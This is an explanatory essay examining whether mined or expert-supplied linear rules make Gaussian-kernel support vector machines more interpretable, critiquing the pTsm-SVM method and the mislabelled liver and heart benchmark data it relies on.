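# Do human-derived linear constraints make a black-box classifier more interpretable? The case of support vector machines

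## Support vector machines and the claim that added rules make them readable

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that sorts inputs into two classes. Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed it at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and biologists, engineers and medical researchers have since used it widely. In its simplest form, an SVM separates two groups of points with a straight line. A more flexible form uses a curved boundary, which often classifies better but is hard for people to understand. Some researchers hold that adding simple rules during training makes the flexible form easier to understand, at least in part. Each rule assigns an input to a class if a few of its measurements satisfy an inequality. A doctor might supply the rule, or an algorithm might find it in the data.

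### How an SVM classifies

An SVM learns from examples. Each example is a list of numbers xᵢ, its features (for a patient, say, the results of several blood tests), together with a label yᵢ that is either +1 or −1. A linear SVM multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and shifts the total by a constant b:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The number f(x) is the score. A positive score puts the input in class +1 and a negative score puts it in class −1. The points with a score of zero form the boundary.

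Many different boundaries may separate the same examples. Training picks the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and that distance is the margin. Ben-Hur, Ong and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines and Kernels for Computational Biology*, a tutorial, show that the margin equals 1/‖w‖ once one scales the score to +1 and −1 at the nearest examples. Here ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, so a wide margin means small weights. Real data rarely separate cleanly, and the usual training problem therefore lets examples violate the margin at a price:

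minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

ξᵢ is the slack of example i. It is zero for an example on the correct side of its margin, between 0 and 1 for one inside the margin but still correctly classified, and above 1 for one that the SVM misclassifies. The constant C sets how heavily training penalizes slack. Researchers also use this kind of inequality, which training may violate at a penalty, to write rules into an SVM.

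Training gives each example a number αᵢ ≥ 0, and the weights are w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. Examples safely beyond the margin have αᵢ = 0, so deleting them would not move the boundary. The examples with αᵢ > 0, which lie on the margin or violate it, are the support vectors. Substituting for w in the score gives f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b. The new input enters only through its dot products with the support vectors, and each dot product roughly measures how similar the two inputs are.

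A kernel is a function k that replaces this product with another measure of similarity. The score becomes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

and the boundary can now bend. This is still how SVM software works: the documentation of a popular programming library, scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, gives the same sum, which runs over the support vectors alone. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²). It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide, about 0.37 when they lie a distance σ apart, and about 0.02 at twice that distance. Ben-Hur and colleagues picture the resulting score as a sum of "bumps", one centred on each support vector. Positive support vectors raise the score around them and negative ones lower it. A large σ makes the bumps broad and the boundary nearly straight, while a small σ lets the boundary wind tightly around individual examples.

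The extra flexibility can improve accuracy, though not always by much. Ben-Hur and colleagues trained SVMs to recognise splice sites from two features of the surrounding sequence. Splice sites are the points where a cell cuts non-coding stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The linear SVM reached 88.2%. A degree-3 polynomial kernel reached 91.4%, and a Gaussian kernel reached 88.6% with σ = 1 but only 77.3% with σ = 0.01, where it overfitted the training examples.

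### Why the Gaussian kind is a black box

Suppose a linear SVM scores patients by f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, with both features scaled to run from 0 to 1. A patient at (0.4, 0.5) scores −0.2 and falls in the negative class. Raising x₁ to 0.6 lifts the score to 0.2 and moves the patient to the positive class. Each feature's weight applies equally to every patient, so a rise of 0.1 in x₁ always adds 0.2 to the score. Hundreds of weights are still hard to read, and *Predicting Chronic Disease Hospitalizations from Electronic Health Records* (2018) gives interpretability as the reason for adding a penalty to a linear SVM that pushes many weights to zero. Its experiments also use a Gaussian-kernel SVM.

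No such list of weights exists for the Gaussian kernel. When a scikit-learn user asked on the project's mailing list how to get feature weights out of a Gaussian-kernel SVM, Mueller (2020), in *ask a question about weights for features in svc with rbf kernel*, replied that kernel SVMs have none. The mathematics leaves little room for them. Differentiating the score shows how fast it changes as feature j rises:

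∂f/∂xⱼ = −(2/σ²) Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ) k(x, xᵢ)

where xᵢⱼ is feature j of support vector i. The answer depends on where the input stands relative to every support vector, in all features at once. The same rise in a blood value may push one patient toward the positive class and another away from it.

The sum is seldom short enough for a reader to follow. A doctor might compare a new patient with three earlier ones, but *Learning primal-dual sparse kernel machines* (2021) lists average counts of 65 to 187 support vectors for ordinary SVMs, most of them with a Gaussian kernel. Steinwart (2003), in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, proved that with a Gaussian kernel and the slack penalty above, the fraction of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, the error rate of the best possible classifier. If that classifier would get 15% of cases wrong, about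 30% of a large training set ends up in the sum, so collecting more data makes the sum longer.

A Gaussian-kernel SVM is a black box in the sense that a person cannot look at its support vectors, αᵢ and b and see how it decides, or say in advance what it will do with a new case. Anyone can still print out these numbers and use them to recompute any score exactly.

Engineers also use "black box" in a second sense, which is easily confused with the first. They call a model white-box if it is derived from the known mechanism of a system, such as the chemistry of a furnace, and black-box if it is learned only from inputs and outputs. By this definition even a linear SVM with three weights is a black box, and adding any fact about the furnace to a model makes it less of one, whether or not the model becomes easier to understand.

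### The claim

Chen, Gao and Zhang make the fullest case for adding rules in *Enhancing Transparency of Black-box Soft-margin SVM by Integrating Data-based Prior Information* (2017). They revised the paper in 2019, and a journal version appeared as *Incorporation of Data-Mined Knowledge into Black-Box SVM for Interpretability* (2022). Their practical concern is controlling blast furnaces, which experienced foremen still largely do by hand. They also mention credit decisions and medical diagnosis, where users want a reason along with a prediction. They use "black box" in both senses.

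Chen and colleagues claim that an SVM becomes partly interpretable when its training pushes it to agree with a few short rules. For example, one rule for a data set about liver disorders is that if 0.63·x₁ − 0.77·x₄ ≤ 0.02, then the class is positive. The rule uses two of the six features, and anyone can check it with a pocket calculator. They reason that an SVM trained with such rules classifies by following them, so a reader can understand it to that extent. They call the result pTsm-SVM, for a partly interpretable soft-margin SVM. The first version of the paper used "transparent" where later ones use "interpretable", which presumably explains the T. In the abstract of the journal version, they claim an advantage over the standard SVM "both in terms of accuracy and interpretability".

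Chen and colleagues contrast this approach with an older one, rule extraction, which works at what they call the output port of the black box. Rule extraction trains the SVM as usual and then looks for rules that describe what it does. These rules can misdescribe the SVM, but they cannot change it. Chen and colleagues' own method works at the input port, where the rules come first and influence how the classifier is trained. The finished classifier still may not follow them everywhere, because training penalizes violations rather than forbidding them.

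They prefer the input port partly because prior knowledge can concern any aspect of a problem, including a model's structure and parameters, whereas extraction explains only the model's reasoning. Most of their other reasons concern prediction. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems, so an algorithm can beat the others on a given problem only if it suits that problem. They add that with limited data, outside knowledge may be the only way to make a model generalise. These are good arguments for putting knowledge into an SVM, but they give no reason to expect that a person will find the trained SVM easier to read.

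Other researchers have tried related ideas. *How to improve the interpretability of kernel learning* (2018) adds a constraint with its own penalty to a least-squares SVM, a variant that penalizes squared errors. The weight on the constraint's penalty represents the importance of interpretability, and setting it to zero restores the ordinary model. A 2024 Chinese paper, *集成数据挖掘知识的可解释最优超球体支持向量机* (roughly, "an interpretable optimal hypersphere SVM that integrates data-mined knowledge"), applies the input-port method to an SVM with a spherical boundary, using circular rules instead of linear ones.

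### Expert rules and mined rules

The rules in pTsm-SVM are mined from the training data by an algorithm. Expert rules, which people supply from their knowledge of the field, were added to SVMs much earlier. *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik, 2002) used two rules that doctors apply in breast cancer prognosis. One predicts that the cancer will return if at least five lymph nodes are affected and the tumour measures at least 4 cm. The other predicts no return if no nodes are affected and the tumour measures at most 1.9 cm. Fung and colleagues wanted better accuracy and a classifier that could work where expertise is available but data are scarce. They did not present the rules as a way to make an SVM readable, and had little need to, since their SVM was already linear. *HIPAD* (2014) adds domain rules to an SVM that also selects features, and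 its stated aim is also better generalisation.

The claim that expert rules make a model more interpretable came later, from the same group that had mined its rules from data. Chen, Fan and Gao (2023), in *Domain Knowledge integrated for Blast Furnace Classifier Design*, propose building experts' experience into black-box models to make them more interpretable and to serve particular industrial goals, and they explicitly separate this experience from knowledge mined from data. Their rules concern the silicon content of the molten iron, which indicates how hot the furnace is. If the last reading was low, failing to recognise another low reading is especially dangerous, so training penalises that mistake more heavily. Such a rule sets the penalty for an error but does not determine the class, so a reader learns more from it about which errors the designers feared than about how the SVM will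 classify a given reading.

The two kinds of rule could help a reader in different ways. A foreman who finds his own rule of thumb in a model will recognize part of how it works, provided that the model really follows the rule. A mined rule may be new to everybody. Chen and colleagues nonetheless call their mined rules "practical domains knowledge", although the evidence for them is the same set of examples the SVM learns from. The rule about x₁ and x₄ is short, but a liver specialist might not know why it should hold.

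### Three questions inside the claim

Whichever kind of rule one adds, the claim raises three questions: whether the trained classifier changes, whether people understand it better, and whether it predicts better. Chen and colleagues answer all three together. Reporting on their benchmark tests, they write that pTsm-SVM is more interpretable than the ordinary SVM because the rules have changed the model's structure and solving algorithm and relate to the background of the data, and in the same sentence they mention its higher accuracy. They still call pTsm-SVM more interpretable on Heart and Ionosphere, two of the eight data sets, where the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. They therefore base their judgment of interpretability on the presence of the rules, without having any readers compare the models.

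Changing a classifier doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Altering σ moves the boundary of a Gaussian-kernel SVM without making the model any clearer to its user. An added rule also moves the boundary, but the score may still be a sum over just as many support vectors. A user can also learn more about a classifier without changing it. Suppose an ordinary SVM already puts every input that satisfies the liver rule in the positive class. Telling a doctor this would give her a true and useful fact about the model without any retraining.

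A classifier can also predict better while being harder to understand. In the splice-site test, the polynomial kernel predicted better than the linear SVM but lacked its readable weights. Chen and colleagues note that accuracy may fall slightly if the mined rules are wrong, but they accept this because they think practical users need interpretability somewhat more urgently than precision. That position makes sense only if interpretability can improve while accuracy falls, in which case test accuracies cannot show whether interpretability has improved.

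## Where the rules come from: experts and the training data

What people can learn about a classifier from a rule depends partly on where the rule came from. The breast cancer rules of Fung and colleagues and the liver rule of Chen and colleagues have the same form, a condition on a few features followed by a class, but the evidence behind them is very different.

### Rules from experts

Fung and colleagues turn each expert rule into a "knowledge set", a region of possible inputs that should all belong to one class. The region contains every x with Bx ≤ b, where each row of the matrix B and the matching entry of b give one linear inequality. The doctors' rule for predicting that a cancer will return becomes −L ≤ −5 and −T ≤ −4, where L is the number of affected lymph nodes and T is the tumour's diameter in centimetres. Unlike a training example, which assigns a single point to a class, a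 knowledge set assigns a whole region, including parts where nobody has yet observed a patient.

The doctors' two rules came from earlier work by Lee, Mangasarian and the surgeon Wolberg. The rules are far from a complete method of prognosis, and doctors use them alongside others. They apply to only 32 of the 110 patients in the data and are correct for 22 of those.

Fung and colleagues also used 14 rules for recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede a gene. Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier had used the same rules in 1990. The rules list the letters biologists expect about 35 and about 10 positions before the start of the gene, and patterns that affect the DNA's shape. Each of these three parts has four alternatives, so the rules become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 knowledge sets. None of the 106 DNA sequences in the data matches the rules, so they cannot classify anything by themselves.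 Yet an SVM trained with them made fewer errors than one trained without them. A promoter that narrowly fails a rule still resembles what the rule describes, and a linear classifier can use that resemblance.

### How the mining algorithm works

Chen and colleagues define prior information as anything known about the problem, and they include data in that, so a pattern found in the training set qualifies. Their algorithm looks for a straight line in the plane of two features with examples of only one class on one side of it. To find a positive rule, it goes through these steps:

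1. Scale every feature so that its values in the training set run from 0 to 1.
2. Choose two features, i and j, and plot the training points by these two values, ignoring all other features.
3. Choose an angle φ. This fixes the direction of the line xᵢ cos φ + xⱼ sin φ + c = 0, while c can still slide it back and forth.
4. Slide the line until as many positive points as possible satisfy xᵢ cos φ + xⱼ sin φ + c ≤ 0, without letting in a single negative point. Count the positive points.
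5. Repeat this for 63 angles, in steps of 0.1 radians around the full circle, and for every pair of features. Keep the line with the highest count.

The algorithm then swaps the classes to find a negative rule. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the liver data has 15 pairs and Sonar, with 60 features, has 1,770. The search still takes only 0.30 seconds for the liver data and 3.61 seconds for Sonar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid of angles could find better lines.

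For a given angle φ, step 4 orders the points by xᵢ cos φ + xⱼ sin φ. The rule includes the positive points with the lowest values and stops at the first negative one. A single negative example therefore decides where the rule ends, and if that example is mislabelled, the rule may be much too small. This is an odd choice for Chen and colleagues, whose first assumption is that real data will probably contain mislabelled examples. They do suggest relaxing the boundaries when they discuss two data sets where the rules did not clearly help.

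### The liver rules

The Liver disorders data describe 345 men by five blood tests and the number of alcoholic drinks they had per day. Chen and colleagues count 200 of the men as positive and 145 as negative. They gave the algorithm a random 70% of the records, about 241, and the winning positive rule was

0.6347·x₁ − 0.7728·x₄ − 0.0156 ≤ 0.

x₁ is the average volume of the man's red blood cells (MCV) and x₄ is the level of an enzyme called AST. The rule covers 13 training points, about 5% of the training set. Other pairs of features did worse: the best line for features 1 and 3 captured 10 positive points, and the best line for features 2 and 6 only two.

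The weights are less precise than they look, because they are the cosine and sine of 5.4 radians, one of the 63 angles on the grid. The same weights, 0.6347 and −0.7728, also appear in the positive rule for German, a data set about bank credit, so a doctor should not read any physiological meaning into the 0.63.

SCI2S's *Liver Disorders (BUPA) data set*, a page by a research group at the University of Granada, lists the range of each feature, and with these ranges one can translate the rule into ordinary units. It comes to roughly MCV ≤ 63 + 0.6 × AST. A man with an AST of 40 satisfies it if his MCV is at most about 87. The negative rule uses features 3 and 5, the enzymes ALT and GGT:

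−0.1288·x₃ + 0.9917·x₅ + 0.0025 ≤ 0,

or roughly GGT ≤ 3.3 + 0.25 × ALT. It picks out men whose GGT is very low compared with their ALT.

BUPA Medical Research's *BUPA liver disorders* (1990) contains all 345 records, so anyone can check the coverage by hand. When the features are scaled by their full ranges, the positive rule covers 19 men and the negative rule covers 14. Neither rule applies to the remaining 312 (90%), so knowing the rules gives a reader no reason to expect a particular class for those men.

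The coverage is small even though the positive rule takes up about 61% of the square of possible values for x₁ and x₄. Most of that area is nearly empty because few of the men had a high AST. In effect, a few examples near one edge determine the class of a large region.

The two rules also contradict each other. For an input with x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0.5 and x₅ = 0, the left side of the positive rule is −0.7728 × 0.5 − 0.0156 = −0.40, and the left side of the negative rule is −0.1288 + 0.0025 = −0.13. Both are below zero, so the positive rule requires the input to be positive and the negative rule requires it to be negative.

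A patient is unlikely to have those values, but one of the 345 men, whose values were more ordinary, came close to the same contradiction. He had an MCV of 87, an ALT of 22, an AST of 55 and a GGT of 9. These values satisfy the positive rule, and they would also have satisfied the negative one if his GGT had been 8.

Chen and colleagues write that one can apply several positive rules, or several negative ones, without worrying about conflicts, because the rules come from different planes. But rules that imply the same class cannot contradict each other, whichever planes they come from. A positive and a negative rule can, and they always do if they share no features, because one can then combine values that satisfy the first with values that satisfy the second. No training example satisfies both rules, since the algorithm lets no negative example into a positive rule and no positive example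 into a negative one. Chen and colleagues impose each rule only at the training points it covers, so the SVM never receives contradictory constraints. However, a person who uses the rules to predict what the SVM will do may encounter an input for which they imply opposite classes.

### Why a rule without training errors may still be false

If someone had written down the positive rule before seeing any data, and it had then classified all 13 men correctly, that would be decent evidence for the rule. Even so, a rule that is wrong for one man in five would classify all 13 correctly about 5% of the time.

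There is much less evidence for the mined rule, because the algorithm slides every line until it makes no errors on the training set. All 945 combinations of pair and angle therefore produce an error-free rule, and they would even if the labels were random. Statistics notes from Carnegie Mellon University call this a common problem, because most methods will find something even if no relationship exists.

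The number of points a rule covers is more informative than its lack of errors. If one shuffled the labels of the 241 training records at random, a single line with a direction chosen in advance would capture 13 or more positive points in about one of every 1,500 shuffles. But the algorithm makes 945 attempts and keeps the best. If these attempts were all different, the expected number of such lines would be about 0.6. Neighbouring angles put the points in nearly the same order, so the real chance of finding at least one is lower, though still far above one in 1,500. For Sonar, the algorithm tries more than 110,000 combinations on about 145 training records.

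A better test is to try the rule on records the algorithm has not seen. The positive rule covers 19 men in the full file and covered 13 in training, which leaves about six new cases, and it is right about all of them. This is mildly encouraging, although a rule that is wrong one time in four would also get all six right 18% of the time. The rule seems to reflect a real pattern in the labels, but the problem is with the labels.

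### What the liver labels record

A positive label in these data does not mean a man has a liver disorder. The label is the seventh column of the file, after the five blood tests and the number of drinks, and is either 1 or 2. BUPA's original documentation describes it only as a "field used to split data into two sets". Many researchers assumed the two sets were sick and healthy men. SCI2S, for example, describes the task as deciding whether a person suffers from alcoholism and gives this column as the answer.

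McDermott and Forsyth (2016), in *Diagnosing a disorder in a classification benchmark*, report that most of the many hundreds of papers using the data as a classification benchmark have misunderstood them and predict an unsuitable variable. Forsyth donated the data. The data set's page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a widely used public archive, now carries the same warning (*Liver Disorders*, 1990). The variable these papers predict is a column that BUPA's researchers created to split the records into a training set and a test set. No column records whether a man had a liver disorder. UCI recommends predicting whether a man drinks more than a chosen amount, as Turney (1995) did in *Cost-Sensitive Classification* with a threshold of three half-pints a day.

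Not every paper applies the correction. *A Novel Multi-Step Finite-State Automaton for Arbitrarily Deterministic Tsetlin Machine Learning* (2020) follows McDermott and Forsyth and predicts drinking, but *Hybrid Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System for Diagnosing the Liver Disorders* (2019) still treats the seventh column as separating healthy men from ill ones.

Chen and colleagues made the same mistake. The number of drinks is one of their six input features, so drinking cannot be what they predict. They took the data from the website of LIBSVM, a popular SVM program, which now lists the data set with five features, 145 training records and 200 test records. These counts match their 145 negative and 200 positive examples. The mined rules also fit this explanation, since all 19 men whom the positive rule covers have a 2 in the seventh column, and all 14 whom the negative rule covers have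 a 1. The positive rule therefore uses a low MCV relative to AST to predict that BUPA's researchers put a man's record in the test set.

The baseline SVM uses blood tests to predict which set a record belongs to and is right about 71% of the time, while always guessing the larger set would be right 58% of the time. BUPA's researchers evidently did not divide the records at random, and neither BUPA nor UCI explains how they did it. A mined rule can thus be short, stay accurate on new records and even help an SVM to predict, and still give a doctor no information about who has a liver disorder.

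The rules are somewhat related to drinking. Of the 19 men who satisfy the positive rule, 15 drank at least three half-pints a day, compared with 51% of all the men. Of the 14 who satisfy the negative rule, 10 drank less than that. But if Chen and colleagues had used drinking as the label, each rule would have had four exceptions, and an algorithm that allows no exceptions in training would almost certainly have rejected both.

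This undermines one of Chen and colleagues' reasons for calling their SVM more interpretable, which is that the mined rules are "highly related to the background of the corresponding data set". For the liver data, which they use to demonstrate the algorithm, the rules relate to how someone organised the data file. A doctor who took the word "positive" in the rule at face value would understand the model less well than one who had never seen the rule.

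The mistake affects only one of their eight data sets. Most of the others have labels that mean what they appear to mean, but two have errors in their documentation. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, report that the documentation of the German credit data mixes up or wrongly describes the values of eight variables. For example, the value documented as owning a home actually means renting one. The other data set is Heart, which shows most clearly what an expert can contribute.

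### What an expert rule can add

In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) found that the chest pain codes in a well-known collection of heart disease data run in the opposite order from their documentation. The Heart data set that Chen and colleagues used is a subset of that collection and has the same error. If the codes are read as documented, 73% of the patients without symptoms had coronary artery disease, compared with 30% of those with typical angina. Cardiologists know that typical angina is the kind of chest pain that most strongly suggests the disease. If a cardiologist had written this as a rule, it would have contradicted the data, and somebody might have asked why.

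Rules mined from the same file cannot clash with it in this way, because the algorithm keeps only rules that fit. None of the rules that Chen and colleagues mined for Heart involves chest pain, but one that did would have reproduced the error while fitting the training data perfectly. People might well have accepted it. Pattabhi examined 32 papers that report how a particular type of chest pain relates to the disease, and 25 have the direction wrong. Nine even offer a medical explanation for the backwards result. Predictive accuracy did not reveal the error, since a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, was exactly as accurate with the wrong names as with the right ones.

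A mined rule differs from an expert's in the information it gives the SVM. It is calculated from the training set, which the SVM already has. Only the decision to look for straight lines in two features that allow no exceptions comes from outside, and Chen and colleagues make that same decision for livers, bank loans and sonar echoes. A mined rule can still change the SVM. Chen and colleagues suggest that it singles out "important" training examples, which then have more influence on the result. This may be useful, but it only gives some of the existing evidence more weight. Bringing in new evidence would require mining the rule from other records, such as those of a second hospital.

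An expert's rule can draw on patients and experiments that are not in the training set. Fung and colleagues show this by training a linear SVM on the two breast cancer rules alone. It was about as accurate as an ordinary SVM trained on all the patients. This would be impossible with mined rules, because they have to be extracted from data.

The doctors' rules failed for 10 of the 32 patients they covered, and Chen and colleagues' algorithm would have discarded the rules for that. But the failures are informative because the doctors did not adjust their rules to fit these patients.

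If a model needs outside knowledge because data are limited, that is a good reason to consult an expert, but not to mine rules from the training data. If 241 records are too few for the SVM, they are also too few for the algorithm that mines its rules.

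## How a rule becomes a constraint during training

Each of the doctors' breast cancer rules covers infinitely many possible patients, but SVM training works with a finite list of inequalities, so using a rule means converting it into finitely many of them. Fung and colleagues found a way to do this exactly for a linear SVM. An exact conversion is much harder with a Gaussian kernel, and pTsm-SVM enforces far less than its rules require.

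### The exact conversion for a linear SVM

Fung and colleagues write the score of a linear SVM as f(x) = w·x − γ. The constant γ stands for −b in the usual formula, which leaves the letter b free for the rule. A rule for the positive class requires every x with Bx ≤ b to have a score of at least 1, which puts it on the positive side of the boundary and outside the margin:

Bx ≤ b implies w·x ≥ γ + 1

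They proved that, if at least one point satisfies Bx ≤ b, this holds exactly when some list of numbers u, with one entry for each inequality in the rule, satisfies

B′u + w = 0, b′u + γ + 1 ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0

Here B′u is the sum of the rows of B, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of u, and b′u is the same weighted sum of the entries of b. The input x no longer appears. The remaining conditions are few and linear in the unknowns w, γ and u, so they can go directly into the training problem.

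Such a u guarantees that the rule holds. Take any x that satisfies Bx ≤ b. Since w = −B′u, we have w·x = −u·(Bx). No entry of u is negative, so u·(Bx) is at most b′u, and w·x is at least −b′u. By the second condition, −b′u is at least γ + 1, so w·x is too, as the rule requires.

The other direction relies on a theorem of the alternative, which says that exactly one of two things is true. Either there is a counterexample, meaning a point that satisfies the rule's condition but scores below 1, or there is a u that proves no counterexample exists. Finding one such u therefore shows that the rule holds without checking infinitely many points.

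Suppose an SVM has two features and the rule is "if x₁ ≥ 2, then positive". Written in the required form, the condition is −x₁ ≤ −2, so B = (−1, 0), b = −2 and u is a single number. The conditions become

−u + w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and −2u + γ + 1 ≤ 0

It follows that w₁ = u ≥ 0, w₂ = 0 and γ ≤ 2w₁ − 1. The SVM therefore cannot use x₂, because the rule leaves x₂ out and so covers points with x₁ = 2 and any value of x₂. If w₂ were 0.1, for example, it would lower the score of the point (2, −1000) by 100, and the SVM would break the rule.

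The same thing happens with any feature that a rule leaves out. *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs*, by Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik, gives an example rule, based on US health guidelines, that a person with a body mass index of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126 is at strong risk of diabetes. The features in the example also include age and blood pressure, but a linear SVM that had to obey this rule strictly could not use them for anyone, including people the rule does not cover.

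Stating a range for the missing feature avoids this. If the first rule becomes "if x₁ ≥ 2 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, then positive", w₂ can take any value. The upper limit on γ stays at 2w₁ − 1 if w₂ is positive and becomes 2w₁ + w₂ − 1 if w₂ is negative. When x₂ always lies between 0 and 1 in practice, both versions of the rule cover the same cases and a person would think them equivalent, but only the version without the range stops the SVM from using x₂.

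Someone who knows the rules may also get the wrong idea of the resulting SVM. One can solve the strict problem by hand for the two breast cancer rules and no patient data. Let w_L be the weight of the number of affected nodes and w_T the weight of the tumour's diameter. The rule for return requires both weights to be at least zero and 5w_L + 4w_T ≥ γ + 1, while the rule for no return requires 1.9w_T ≤ γ − 1. Fung and colleagues' SVM keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, and the smallest sum is at w_L = 0.4, w_T = 0 and γ = 1. This SVM predicts that the cancer will return if at least three nodes are affected, whatever the size of the tumour, but a doctor who had seen only the rules would expect size to matter. With the more common penalty ½‖w‖², w_L would be about 0.34 and w_T about 0.14, and the SVM would still obey both rules.

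A linear SVM cannot strictly satisfy both of the mined liver rules. The positive rule allows non-zero weights only for x₁ and x₄, and the negative rule only for x₃ and x₅, so all the weights must be zero. Then γ would have to be both at most −1 and at least 1.

### What slack changes

Rules may conflict with each other or with the data, so Fung and colleagues let training break them for a penalty. B′u + w may differ from zero by an amount r, and b′u + γ + 1 may exceed zero by an amount ρ. Training adds the penalty μ(r + ρ) to the total it minimises. Setting μ to zero gives the ordinary SVM, and a large μ gives the strict version if that has a solution.

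In the two-feature example, w₂ can now differ from zero, but this adds a penalty of μ|w₂| to the training objective. The objective already includes |w₂|, so the rule raises the penalty per unit of weight from 1 to 1 + μ. The SVM will still use x₂ if it helps enough in classifying the training examples.

Suppose training ends with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.1 and γ = 1. At x₁ = 2 the score is 1 + 0.1x₂, which is positive only when x₂ is above −10. The SVM follows the rule for some inputs and breaks it for others. The slack is only 0.1, but a reader cannot tell from it where the exceptions are.

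Kunapuli and colleagues also point out that a rule has no effect on the classifier if its whole region already lies beyond the margin. Deleting such a rule would leave the SVM unchanged, at least if the region is of limited size. A list of the rules used in training therefore does not show which of them affected the classifier.

Their own method corrects the rules during training. It can shift and rotate the lines that bound a rule's region, with a penalty for each change, so that the region no longer crosses the SVM's boundary. They hope experts will learn from the corrections. This seems better for interpretability than slack alone, because the reader gets a revised rule that is closer to what the SVM does.

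Fung and colleagues suggest the simpler correction of adding the SVM's own boundary to the rule as another condition. The new rule is always true, but a reader can apply it only after computing the SVM's score, so it is useless as an explanation.

### Rules for curved boundaries

The rule can be converted exactly into a constraint because w·x is linear in x. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is a sum of Gaussian functions and is not linear in x, so no theorem of the alternative applies to the search for a counterexample.

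Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2003), in *Knowledge-Based Nonlinear Kernel Classifiers*, first applied the theorem to the linear SVM and then added the kernel. Their linear conditions contain dot products between the training examples and the rows of B, and they replaced these dot products with kernel values. They call the result a "surrogate" for the rule. A Gaussian kernel measures how close two inputs are, but a row of B is not an input. For the rule x₁ ≥ 2, the row is (−1, 0), so training compares each patient with an imaginary patient whose two values are −1 and 0. Writing the same rule as 2x₁ ≥ 4 changes the row to (−2, 0), which changes the constraint. The method improved predictions in a test on an artificial checkerboard, but a person cannot tell from the rule what constraint the SVM had to satisfy.

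Mangasarian and Wild, in *Nonlinear Knowledge-Based Classification*, solved this problem by leaving the rule in terms of the original features. They write its condition as g(x) ≤ 0, where g can be linear or curved, and require that for some v ≥ 0

f(x) − m + v·g(x) ≥ 0 for every x in Γ

The number m is the lowest score the rule permits, usually 0 or 1, and Γ is the part of the input space to consider. If an input satisfies the rule's condition, v·g(x) is zero or negative, so the score must be at least m. For other inputs, v·g(x) may be positive, which loosens the requirement.

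This condition guarantees the rule for any kernel. The converse needs further assumptions, among them a convex kernel and nonnegative coefficients, and a Gaussian-kernel SVM satisfies neither. The condition can therefore exclude classifiers that obey the rule. For example, if the rule is x₁ ≥ 2 with m = 1, and the score climbs steeply just before x₁ = 2 and then stays at 1, the rule holds but no v satisfies the condition. The steep climb requires a large v, but a large v would require the score to keep rising beyond x₁ = 2.

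The bigger difficulty is that the condition still depends on x, so each of the infinitely many points in Γ gives a separate inequality. Mangasarian and Wild therefore impose the condition only on a mesh, a finite set of points, and give each point its own slack. In their checkerboard test they used 100 evenly spaced points in each of two squares with sides of 0.5, so neighbouring points were about 0.06 apart. In their test on breast cancer data they imposed the rules only at the data points of patients whom the rules covered. They had drawn these rules themselves, from a plot of the labelled patients, to simulate a surgeon's advice.

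The classifier can still break the rule between the points of a mesh. A finer mesh reduces this risk but soon has too many points, because a rule about two features must hold for all values of the others, so the mesh must cover every feature. With ten values per feature, a mesh has 100 points for two features and a million for the six features of the liver data.

If all the chosen points satisfy the rule's condition, v has no use either. At those points g(x) is zero or negative, so a positive v only makes the requirement harder to meet. The best choice is v = 0, and the constraint becomes

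f(xᵢ) ≥ m − zᵢ

where zᵢ is the slack. The rule has turned into a list of points with a class for each, much like extra training examples. This can be valuable when an expert's rule supplies classes for points where nobody has collected data. But if the points are existing training examples that already have the same label, the SVM only receives a second penalty for the same mistake.

### What pTsm-SVM minimises

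Chen and colleagues adopt Mangasarian and Wild's constraint. With the usual penalties and simpler notation, pTsm-SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + λ₊ Σ ζⱼ + λ₋ Σ ωₕ

The first term is the margin term of an ordinary SVM. With a kernel it equals ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and training optimizes the values of α. Chen and colleagues use a version called ν-SVM, in which each αᵢ lies between 0 and 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, and the αs add up to at least ν. These limits replace the explicit penalty for training errors.

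The second term penalises violations of positive rules, where ζⱼ is how far the score at a point covered by a positive rule falls below m. The third term does the same for negative rules, where ωₕ is how far the score lies above −m. The constants λ₊ and λ₋ set the weights of these penalties.

Chen and colleagues call the first term the black-box part of the model and the other two the white-box part, and write that one can control the ratio of "black to white". This ratio shows how much the penalties count in training, but it does not measure how much of the SVM's behaviour a reader could predict.

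The paper acknowledges that each rule's constraint should hold at infinitely many points, but its experiments impose it only at the training examples that the rule covers, out of concern that the extra inequalities from a mesh would be redundant or cause overfitting. The positive liver rule thus becomes 13 constraints, all on men who already had positive labels.

When v is zero, its best value, training uses only the list of examples the rule covers, not the rule's formula. If a different rule about other blood tests had covered the same 13 men, the SVM would have been identical, so it is hard to see how the original rule could explain the SVM better than the other one.

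No constraint applies to the rest of the rule's region, most of which contains no data. In a Gaussian-kernel SVM, the kernel values approach zero as an input gets farther from every support vector, so the score approaches −γ. If γ is positive, the SVM classifies these distant inputs as negative, even those covered by a positive rule. Chen and colleagues list enforcing rules over entire regions as future work.

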